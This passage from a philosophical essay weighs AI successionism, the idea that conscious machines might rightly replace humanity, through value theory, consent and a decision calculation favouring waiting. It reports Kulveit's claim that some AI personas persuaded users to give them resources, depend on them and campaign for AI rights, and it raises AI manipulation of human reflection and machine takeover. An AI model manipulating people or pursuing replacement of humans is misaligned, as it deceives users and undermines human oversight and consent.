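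Advocates might answer that people learn from their own pain that pain is bad, and that impartial benevolence extends this lesson to everyone else's pain. This is the best available way to discredit partiality while keeping the value of happiness, but it works only if impartial benevolence does not have a discreditable origin of its own, whether biological or cultural. Religions that preach concern for all can recruit strangers, and societies whose members trust strangers can trade over long distances. These advantages might have helped such societies spread, along with their ethics, whether or not the ethics was correct. Even if the principle survives this objection, it does not by itself give people a duty to create happy machines, and neither does rejecting speciesism.

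### Futures that advocates recoil from

Advocates of succession sometimes rely on recoil themselves when deciding which successors would be worth having. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a society full of technological marvels but with nobody conscious, which he called a Disneyland with no children. Hardly any successionist would want humanity to make way for that. The episode of Faggella's interview series, The Trajectory, with the astrophysicist Martin Rees is titled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". According to the show notes, Rees thinks the real tragedy would be wasting the chance of a far more diverse and potent future, not losing our species. But the title makes stepping aside depend on consciousness, presumably because a future without it seems worthless.

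Most advocates also reject successors with trivial goals. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent AI that turns the planet into paperclips. It would be more capable than any human and would have taken control, but few people think it would be a worthy successor.

Several proposals for what the successors should maximise have also failed because people recoiled from their implications. Sutton, as AI Frontiers quotes him, would accept human extinction if humanity were keeping the universe from being the best it could be. Applying that test requires knowing what makes a universe good. Technologists sometimes suggest complexity, because brains and societies are complex. Mathematicians can measure the complexity of a text by the length of the shortest computer program that would print it. A million repetitions of "ab" are very simple, since a one-line program can print them. *Hamlet*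 is much more complex, but a random string of letters as long as *Hamlet* is more complex still, because no program much shorter than the string will reproduce it. If this kind of complexity made a universe good, the best universe would be pure noise.

Entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, is no better a candidate. It reaches its maximum when all matter has spread out into a thin, even gas. Negentropy, the distance below that maximum, is greatest when matter is in perfect order at absolute zero, where nothing happens. The critic who tested Faggella's theory on love gives these examples and suspects that intelligence seems a better candidate only because nobody has defined it precisely enough to show what its maximum would look like. But Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical definition in 2007. Their formula scores an agent by how much reward it would collect across all computable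 environments, with simpler ones counting for more. An agent could score very highly without feeling anything, and its score would not depend on whether the things it is rewarded for are worth doing.

These extreme cases show only that no single one of these quantities is all that matters. Complexity and intelligence could still have value. A successionist could also look for a better measure. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann, for example, defined a kind of complexity that is low for both noise and perfect order. But if she chose his measure because noise and frozen matter seem worthless, she would be relying on her own intuitions.

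Maximizing happiness also leads to an awkward result, the hedonium that Schwitzgebel and Garza describe. Advocates who value happiness therefore recoil from different futures than advocates who value capacities.

| Imagined future | If only happiness matters | If only capacities matter |
|---|---|---|
| Brilliant machines that feel nothing | Worthless | Excellent |
| Blissful machines that want only to make paperclips | Excellent | Depends on how capable they are |
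| Blissful matter that never thinks | Excellent | Worthless |

Someone who finds all three futures disappointing thinks that happiness and capacities both matter. She probably thinks something else matters too, since the paperclip makers might be brilliant. She may want successors who spend their time on something worthwhile. But what seems worthwhile to her may just be what interests humans, and a critic can ask why it is acceptable for her to prefer philosophers to paperclip makers if it is not acceptable for her opponents to prefer humans to machines.

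### Choosing which recoil to trust

An advocate might trust only reactions that persist when irrelevant causes are absent. The recoils from Disneyland and from Erler's sleepwalker do well by this standard because fear does not explain them. The ordinary aversion to succession does badly because it is mixed with fear of dangerous machines. But if people still recoiled from voluntary replacement after researchers had removed fear and doubts about machine minds, advocates who used this standard would have to take that reaction seriously.

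Advocates might also trust a recoil from a future only when someone can explain what is wrong with it. In the Disneyland case, there is nobody for whom anything goes well. Opponents have found it harder to say what is wrong with voluntary replacement by happier conscious machines, so this principle gives advocates an advantage. But it also counts against some kinds of succession. AI Frontiers cites the "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gets so much pleasure from any resource that a utilitarian should let it have everything. Most people recoil from this and can easily explain that everyone else would have nothing. An advocate who relies on this principle can therefore defend voluntary replacement but not a takeover that starves the humans who remain.

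In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom call such creatures "super-beneficiaries" and consider a compromise that gives them 99.99 percent of resources and humans 0.01 percent. AI Frontiers objects that humans would be living in a terrarium. But the Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so 0.01 percent of them would be at least ten million. People who still recoil after doing this arithmetic may mind that humanity would no longer be at the centre of things, or may doubt that the super-beneficiaries would keep the bargain, but they are probably not worried about poverty.

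The requirement for an explanation has limits, because every explanation ends somewhere. If someone asks why it matters that nobody is conscious in Disneyland, an advocate can only say that without experience nothing seems to matter. An opponent could likewise say that the end of humanity simply seems to matter. The advocate's answer is more secure, mainly because almost everyone, including her opponents, agrees that experience is important, while many thoughtful people deny that the species is important in itself. This is a good reason to be more confident that Disneyland would be worthless than that voluntary replacement would be a loss. It doesn't support the advocate's claim that greater minds matter more, because thoughtful people disagree about that too.

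Some successionists do not need a formula. One reader of the debate imagines a person fifty years from now who finds her AI companion so compassionate, intelligent and poetic that she would rather leave the future to him than have children. She judges his character much as people judge their friends. If she knows him well and he has not deceived her, it is hard to see why her judgement should count for less than the aversion of people who have never met such a being.

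*The Memetics of AI Successionism* warns against mistaking better persuasion for better moral philosophy. Kulveit wrote in 2025 that some personas of ChatGPT 4o had already persuaded people to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights. He expects later systems to be better at this. AI characters that claim to be conscious and make users feel protective may spread because those claims persuade people, whether or not they are true. As people spend more time with AIs, they may come to feel more favourable towards machine successors, and it will be difficult to tell how much of the change comes from knowing the machines better.

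### Where successionism comes from

The ideas in favour of succession may have discreditable causes even if machines do nothing to promote them. Kulveit traces them to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could end in catastrophe, but they also want to see themselves as good. They may grieve at the thought that machines will make human achievements irrelevant, and they don't want to be on the losing side of history. Successionism relieves all these discomforts by casting the builders as heroes and the outcome as good. Kulveit argues that people in a culture combine existing ideas in many ways, and that the combinations that relieve a common discomfort tend to spread, whether or not they are true. Successionism can draw on contempt for human failings, the fight against prejudice, and the thought that AIs are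 our children.

If he is right, the number of successionists in AI companies is weak evidence for their view, because the discomfort would produce many of them whether or not the view is true. But he supports his account with quotations, not measurements of how anyone felt before adopting the view. One reader objected that most successionists never felt the fear or sadness, because they had always assumed technological progress was good. Researchers could test this by following people who join AI companies and recording their worries before and after their opinions change. Moravec and Minsky published their views decades before today's AI industry existed, so its tensions can't explain where the idea came from, though they might help explain why it has become popular.

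The critic who discussed complexity and entropy looks instead for cultural causes of the advocates' views. He suggests that people in San Francisco see human misery on the pavement and gleaming machines on the road, and may conclude that humanity has failed. He adds that modern institutions trust procedures more than anyone's judgement, so handing decisions to a machine seems a natural next step. He gives most weight to an almost religious feeling, which he says he shares, that mathematics is a purer world than the human one. People who have spent years mastering it may come to think that what is best about human life could exist in a purer form without humans. The moral progress of recent centuries has also come partly from extending concern to women, other races and animals, and replacing humanity with AI can look like the next extension.

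The critic accepts that none of this history discredits successionism by itself. San Francisco also explains less about the view than he suggests, since Sutton has worked for decades in Alberta, Moravec wrote in Pittsburgh, and Rees lives in Cambridge, England. The critic's remark about mathematics is more useful because it includes an argument. When a mathematician finds a proof beautiful, that is evidence that her experience of it is valuable, but not that proofs would be valuable if nobody were there to enjoy them. This argument counts against successors who merely calculate, but not against conscious ones, since they could enjoy the proof too.

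Critics could explain fear of AI in much the same way, as one commenter on the essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* pointed out. People who believe that AI may destroy humanity also get to be heroes for trying to save it, and frightening ideas spread easily. The commenter thought it bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and saw the essay as a new weapon for one side, though more sophisticated than calling worried people neurotic.

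Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about the spread of beliefs in AI doom and had made notes for an essay on the subject. He agreed that he could have used several ideologies as examples, but said that explaining how almost any ideology spreads tends to weaken it. If so, a successionist who loses confidence after reading his essay has learned little about whether succession would be good, because a similar essay would have weakened a true belief too. The commenter had suggested splitting the essay into three parts: a neutral account of how ideas spread, then the arguments against successionism, and only then an explanation of why people believe it.

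## What the aversion can justify if it is weak evidence or none

Suppose psychologists could explain the opponents' aversion to succession and the advocates' enthusiasm for it so fully that neither was evidence about which future would be better. The opponents might still have good reasons to prevent succession. How good a future is might depend partly on what they care about, others might be obliged to give weight to their wishes, and not knowing which future is better might be a reason to wait.

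### Value that depends on caring

In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), the philosopher David Lewis proposed that something of the right kind is valuable if and only if we would value it under ideal conditions. He noted that this leaves open what valuing is, which conditions are ideal, and who "we" are. On the first two questions, he held that to value something is to want to want it, and that conditions are ideal when a person imagines the thing as fully and vividly as possible.

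Recoiling from succession is therefore not enough to make it bad. Just as a smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes does not value smoking, someone who wishes she didn't shudder at robots does not value avoiding them. But if she is glad that she cares about humanity, and would still care after fully imagining the alternatives, then she values its survival. If the rest of us are like her, humanity's survival is valuable. However, it may be impossible to imagine the alternatives fully. If the successors' minds were as far from ours as ours are from ants', nobody could imagine their lives well enough to compare them with human ones, and Lewis's test might be inconclusive.

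An opponent of succession could appeal to Lewis's other views. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, reports that Lewis rejected "universalistic" ethics as "a betrayal of our particular affections". He thought moral aims were egocentric, in a broad sense that covers concern for one's family, country, or planet and its inhabitants. But he was arguing against moral concern for evils in other possible worlds, and conscious machines built on Earth would also inhabit our planet.

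Sharon Street is a constructivist. According to *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, she holds that whether someone has a reason to do something depends on that person's own evaluative point of view. Schwartz and Velasco (2018) describe the core idea as the view that claims about what people ought to do are true because of those people's practical commitments. Kantian constructivists think that anyone who reasons about what to do is committed to certain duties, but Street thinks the content of people's reasons depends on what they happen to value.

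She distinguishes valuing from wanting with an example that *Constructivism about reasons part 3* (2010) retells. A man's diseased leg will threaten his life unless a surgeon amputates it. He may want both to live and to keep the leg. But if he values his life, he has a reason to have the operation, however much he dreads it.

The example can be used against either side. Someone who values her language, her religion or the work of a scientific tradition may be committed to wanting people to carry it on, even if she has never thought about human extinction. But someone whose deepest commitment is to the happiness of all conscious beings may have a reason to accept replacement, and her aversion would then be like the man's dread of the operation.

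On either view, evolution helped to determine what is valuable to people by making them care about humanity, so it did not lead them away from some separate truth about humanity's value. False beliefs can still discredit the aversion. If a woman opposes machine successors only because she wrongly thinks they would feel nothing, her opposition does not reflect what she values.

### What would survive reflection

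Many philosophers therefore appeal to what people would care about if they knew more and thought more clearly. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, calls this view idealizing subjectivism and illustrates its appeal with people who are mistaken about their own values. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot, and he would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. Betty is passionate about a cause only because she wants to impress a friend, and she would drop it if she realised this.

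Successionists could make Betty's mistake as easily as their opponents could. An engineer might welcome machine successors because his colleagues do, and lose interest after changing jobs. People can also stop caring about something without discovering that it is worthless. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), the symposium that included Lewis's paper, Michael Smith quotes the philosopher Michael Stocker's observation that people who are exhausted, ill or in despair may still see what is good but lack the will to pursue it. Some of the people Teslo met in San Francisco seemed resigned to a handover. Their lack of resistance may reflect their morale more than what they would value if they felt better.

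Carlsmith once treated idealizing subjectivism as his best guess, but he doubts it can supply an authoritative standard. Nobody with a human brain could have full information, so he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, which compute something that humans have no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a little like happiness, but probably not conscious. He warns Carlsmith that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith does not know whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has become an alien whose tastes should mean nothing to him.

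Galaxy Joe is himself a posthuman, so someone who wanted her fully informed self to decide whether posthumans should replace humanity would be letting a posthuman decide. She might get a more reliable answer from a modestly improved self, one who had slept well, understood the science and heard the best arguments. But that self would know much less, and might still be wrong about what the successors' lives would be like.

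It is also hard to say which changes of mind count as improvements. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist will consider it brainwashing before she reads it and eye-opening afterwards. If egoism were true or false independently of anyone's attitudes, we could in principle ask whether the novel had led her towards the truth. Idealizing subjectivism rules that question out, because it holds that the right kind of reflection determines what is valuable to her. The same problem would arise for someone who came to favour succession after ten years with an AI companion.

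Carlsmith considers several ways to choose the right kind of reflection. One is to pick a procedure without consulting the person, such as giving her all the relevant facts. But the order in which she learns them may affect the values she ends up with, and facts alone don't determine how she should weigh her love of humanity against her concern for happiness. Another is to use whatever procedure she now prefers, but she may be undecided about that too, and there would be no way to correct her present preference. A third is to use the procedure her improved self would prefer, but she would have to know how to improve herself before she could identify it, and someone brainwashed into loving paperclips could also approve of the brainwashing.

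He concludes that people must to some extent choose what to value rather than simply discover it. Their possible improved selves can advise them but not decide for them. But he notes that those selves may agree about a lot. None of his plausible future selves wants to devote the world's resources to eating bricks, so doing that really would be a mistake for him.

Most people's improved selves would probably agree that it would be terrible to kill everyone and leave the planet to machines that felt nothing. We have less reason to expect them to agree about voluntary replacement by happier conscious machines, since thoughtful people already disagree about it. Attitude-dependence therefore supports the aversion most firmly in cases where opponents of replacement have plenty of other arguments.

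One of Carlsmith's readers suggested proceeding in small steps, with each slightly wiser version of a person deciding the next step. Carlsmith thought it reasonable to defer to this process. Panickssery similarly says she would accept very gradual change if each generation endorsed the next. This approach guards against sudden mistakes, but a long series of small steps can still lead to an outcome that would have horrified the person who took the first one.

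### The successors' attitudes

If people's attitudes make human survival valuable, the successors' attitudes would presumably make their survival valuable too. The successors might be glad that they had replaced us. Since there could be far more of them than of us, a successionist could argue that the same reasoning supports replacement.

That argument requires adding up everyone's attitudes, including those of beings who will exist only if humanity makes way for them. If these attitudes could justify creating the beings who hold them, the same reasoning could justify almost any project. An engineer who wanted to cover the Earth in paperclips could first design trillions of minds that would be delighted with the result. Their delight would be a poor reason to create them, though it might be a reason to treat them well once they existed.

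Street asks what a particular agent has reason to do given that agent's values, and for Lewis what is valuable depends on who "we" are, so neither adds up attitudes in this way. On either view, humans would consult their own values when deciding whether to build successors, and successors would consult theirs when deciding whether to preserve themselves. Both could decide correctly, and there would be no neutral standpoint from which one future was better. An opponent who defends the aversion this way must give up the claim that a human future would be better from every point of view.

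She also has to admit that humans disagree. Faggella and Sutton are human, and if they would still favour succession after reflection, then relative to their values they have reasons to bring it about. Attitude-dependence only explains what each side has reason to want. To settle which side should get its way, they need an account of what people owe each other when their values conflict.

### The need for people to come after us

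People might owe it to each other not to ruin what makes their lives worth living. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler conjectured that much of what people value now depends on their confidence that others will live after them. He called those future people the collective afterlife. Danaher summarises Scheffler's argument in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. Suppose you will live a long and normal life, but you know that thirty days after your death a catastrophe will destroy all human life. Scheffler thinks many of your projects would lose their point and you would probably feel grief and despair, even though you would not die any sooner.

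Someone looking for a cure for cancer, for example, might see little reason to continue the search if nobody would be left to need it. Scheffler infers that people care about more than their own experiences, and that they want the things they value to continue. In another version, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, humanity has become infertile, so nobody dies early. This is closer to voluntary replacement, except that humanity has no successors.

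Danaher argues that machines could be our successors. He thinks the collective afterlife needs beings who are like humans, but they don't have to belong to our species. They would have to perceive the world much as we do and care about similar things, so they could take part in the projects we leave behind. They should also be less prone to illness and injury than humans, and so more likely to last. His argument is about giving more meaning to the lives of people alive today, regardless of whether the machines benefit, and it doesn't require humanity to end.

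Whether machines could carry on our projects depends on the project. They could finish a proof, look after a library or sing in a language its last human speakers had taught them. But a cure for cancer would be useless to machines as robust as Danaher wants them to be, and novels about growing old might mean little to readers who never age. A grandmother who hopes that her family will continue would need to think of the machines as family. Faggella hopes for successors much less like us than Danaher's, with minds that exceed ours as ours exceed those of rodents. They might have no interest in our unfinished work.

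Danaher notes that Scheffler first put his claim in terms of people's attitudes, then suggested that the future itself must matter too. If people learned that humanity was doomed, few would think that a pill to make them forget it would restore the value of their projects. An AI company could similarly comfort the last humans with a false story about successors who treasured human music, but the musicians among them would still not have what they wanted.

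Scheffler's conjecture is about how people would react, and Danaher says that readers who don't share the reaction are unlikely to find the argument moving. The surveys offer some indirect support for the conjecture, since more than four in five participants ranked universal sterility as worse than a catastrophe that spared a fifth of humanity. But people already know that humanity will not last for ever, and few despair. Perhaps they need only the next few generations to exist. If so, a replacement spread over many centuries would do very little harm to people alive today, while one that began with their own children might harm them a great deal.

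If Scheffler is right, Shiller underestimates how much replacement would harm the living, because even comfortable people could find that much of what they had worked for no longer had a point.

### Replacement without consent

Imposing a change on people can wrong them even if it makes the world better. The man with the diseased leg has a strong reason to have it amputated. But if he understands the danger and refuses, a surgeon who drugs him and operates anyway saves his life but wrongs him, because the decision about his leg is his to make, even if he makes it unwisely.

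If machines or their makers replaced humanity against most people's wishes, they would wrong far more people in a similar way. They would decide who ruled those people, whether their families could continue, and what became of everything they had built. The people replaced would have a valid objection even if a human future would be no better.

Since Shiller rules out force and allows that people may have a right to natural children, his thesis might change very little in practice. If even a tenth of humanity kept having children, the species would survive. Humans would then live alongside their successors instead of being replaced by them, unless everyone came to share Shiller's view or the remaining humans lost the land and energy they needed.

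He also thinks the reasons for replacement grow stronger if the successors could enjoy a perpetual utopia, since the benefits would accumulate with every generation. A less scrupulous advocate could ask why one generation's wishes should prevent so much happiness, and someone who believes that only the outcome matters has no simple answer. But the surgeon's patient has the right to refuse an operation even when it would give him fifty more good years, and most people would say he also has the right to refuse if his organs could save five strangers.

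The wish to avoid replacement justifies only some demands. A majority's dislike of interracial marriage never entitled it to forbid those marriages, and a dislike of conscious machines might not justify forbidding others to build a few harmless ones. People have a much stronger claim to keep their homes, their votes and the chance to raise children. If nobody can build powerful machines without putting these at risk, the majority is entitled to object to anyone building them, because the danger falls on everyone.

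Humans would also need to give or refuse their consent before anyone created conscious machines that could outvote them. Once billions of these machines existed and had votes, a majority could favour replacement even if no human had changed their mind.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit goes further and denies that people alive today may decide on extinction at all, because they would be deciding for every potential future human and betraying ancestors who struggled to get us here. This would rule out replacement even if everyone alive agreed to it. But potential humans are in the same position as potential machines, since neither would be around to complain if people chose the other. Many ancestors would also have objected to religious freedom or the equality of women. Respect for what they went through is a reason to take the decision seriously, but not to give them a veto.

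### The arithmetic of waiting

Kulveit's other, more modest suggestion is that humanity should improve itself before it considers handing over to successors, because he thinks it is far from the limits of its own wisdom, both individually and collectively. A wiser humanity might choose a handover after reflection, which would be very different from being forced into one by competition. He also points out that replacing humanity might destroy things of value that nobody yet understands. That ignorance is a reason for caution even if the aversion is unreliable.

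A simple calculation shows when waiting is better than replacing humanity now. Let *p* be the probability that replacement would cause an irreversible loss of size *L*. Otherwise, replacement brings a gain *G*. Waiting reduces that gain by a fraction *d* because the successors arrive later. All values are relative to a future in which humanity simply continues.

Replacing humanity now has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. Suppose that waiting reveals the truth. People would then go ahead only if replacement was good, and waiting would have an expected value of (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*G*. Subtracting one from the other shows that waiting is better when

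*pL* > (1 − *p*)*dG*.

The left side is the expected loss that waiting avoids, and the right side is the expected gain that waiting gives up. If there is a 10 percent chance of a loss as large as the possible gain, and waiting uses up 1 percent of the gain, the left side is 0.1*G* and the right side is 0.009*G*. The expected loss avoided is then about eleven times the expected gain given up. The next table changes one figure at a time.

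| Assumptions | Expected loss avoided by waiting | Expected cost of delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 10%, *d* = 1%, *L* = *G* | 0.1 | 0.009 | Wait |
| *p* falls to 1% | 0.01 | 0.0099 | Almost equal |
| *d* rises to 20% | 0.1 | 0.18 | Replace now |
| *G* is 50 times *L* (measured in units of *L*) | 0.1 | 0.45 | Replace now |

With the original values of *d*, *L* and *G*, even a successionist who was 98 percent confident should wait, so whether the aversion is evidence makes little practical difference. If it had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, it would raise *p* from 10 to about 14 percent, but waiting was already much better at 10 percent.

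There is still a case for waiting in the last row of the table, because an irreversible mistake could destroy the chance of getting the gain later. That row may look like the successionist's best reply, since Shiller's successors might be so numerous and happy that the gain would far exceed the loss of the human world. But suppose a human world is worth 1 unit and a world of happy machines is worth 200. If people hand over to machines that turn out to feel nothing, they lose both the human world and the chance to build conscious machines once they know how. That loss is close to 200 units, about as large as the possible gain of 199.

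This reply works for mistakes about which successors to build, but less well for the mistake of thinking that a machine could replace what is valuable about humans. Someone unsure whether a machine could do so has to compare how much humanity matters on one moral view with how much happiness matters on another, and philosophers have no agreed way to make that comparison.

### The cost of delay

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom estimated that a civilisation spread across our local supercluster of galaxies could support so many people that every second's delay in settling it loses trillions of possible lives. That is a reason to hurry, but the stars will last for billions of years, so even a long delay uses up only a tiny part of what is possible. He concluded that, for a utilitarian, lowering the risk of permanently losing this future by one percentage point would be worth a delay of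 more than ten million years.

If the gain from succession built up steadily over a billion years, the 1 percent in the example would correspond to a delay of ten million years. Waiting a thousand years would lose only one millionth of the gain. With *L* equal to *G*, waiting that long would be better unless the chance of an irreversible loss was below about one in a million. Utilitarians who find succession attractive because the future could be enormous therefore have a strong reason not to hurry.

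A delay matters more to people who care mainly about those already alive. Someone who hopes to become a posthuman by uploading her mind may die during even a fifty-year wait, and it is little comfort to her that the stars will still be there afterwards. That gives her a reason to want faster research on uploading, but not to want everyone else replaced.

Waiting also risks humanity destroying itself in the meantime. Suppose that such a catastrophe would leave no successors and be as bad as *L*. In the original example, the expected value is 0.8 for replacing humanity now and 0.891 for waiting. A 5 percent chance of catastrophe during the wait would lower the value of waiting to about 0.796, slightly below that of replacing humanity now. The median respondent in one survey of Americans put the chance of human extinction this century at 5 percent.

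That result assumes that the successors would be safe from catastrophe and that creating them would not add to the danger. Both assumptions are generous, since a rush to build powerful machines could cause the catastrophe. Humanity could also insure itself while giving up less if it prepared successors only as a fallback, as Lavazza and Vilaça propose.

### What could go wrong while people reflect

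The calculation also assumed that waiting would reveal the truth. Science might eventually settle whether certain machines are conscious, but philosophers have argued about what makes a good life for more than two thousand years. Carlsmith's doubts also raise the possibility that different ways of reflecting would lead people to different answers, none of them uniquely correct.

Waiting can be worthwhile even if it will probably settle nothing. Suppose waiting has a chance *r* of revealing the truth, and that otherwise people learn nothing and go ahead with replacement anyway. Waiting is then better when *rpL* exceeds (1 − *p*)*dG*. With the original figures, *r* only has to be above 9 percent. That does not seem hard to reach, because some of the most important doubts about succession concern machine minds, where research could make progress.

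Reflection that misleads people is more dangerous than reflection from which they learn nothing. During the wait, AI systems might persuade people that machines are conscious and deserve to inherit the Earth, whether or not that is true. This adds little harm for someone who would otherwise have replaced humanity immediately, because she would have made the same mistake sooner. It matters more to someone inclined to rule replacement out for good. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that replacement would be a serious loss, again as large as the possible gain. Waiting would still be better for her than a permanent ban, unless there was more than about a two-thirds chance that manipulation would make people accept replacement regardless of the truth.

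Governments or companies that profited from machine labour might also manipulate people in the other direction, teaching them to despise machines. Humanity might then refuse for ever to make way for successors who deserved to take over. In the original example, a risk of this above about 10 percent would make immediate replacement the better choice. A successionist could also count the suffering of the machines that such a society would exploit. People who defend waiting therefore need to protect the reflection from both kinds of pressure, for instance by ensuring that nobody with a financial interest in the answer controls what people hear about machine minds.

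Finally, the calculation treats humanity as a single decision-maker. A company that waits alone may only leave the decision to a less patient rival, so the argument supports agreements that bind everyone more than it supports restraint by one company. Such agreements could still allow research on consciousness, better medicine and longer lives, since only irreversible steps need to wait. Creating even a few conscious machines may be such a step, because people who later regretted it could not permanently switch the machines off without killing someone.
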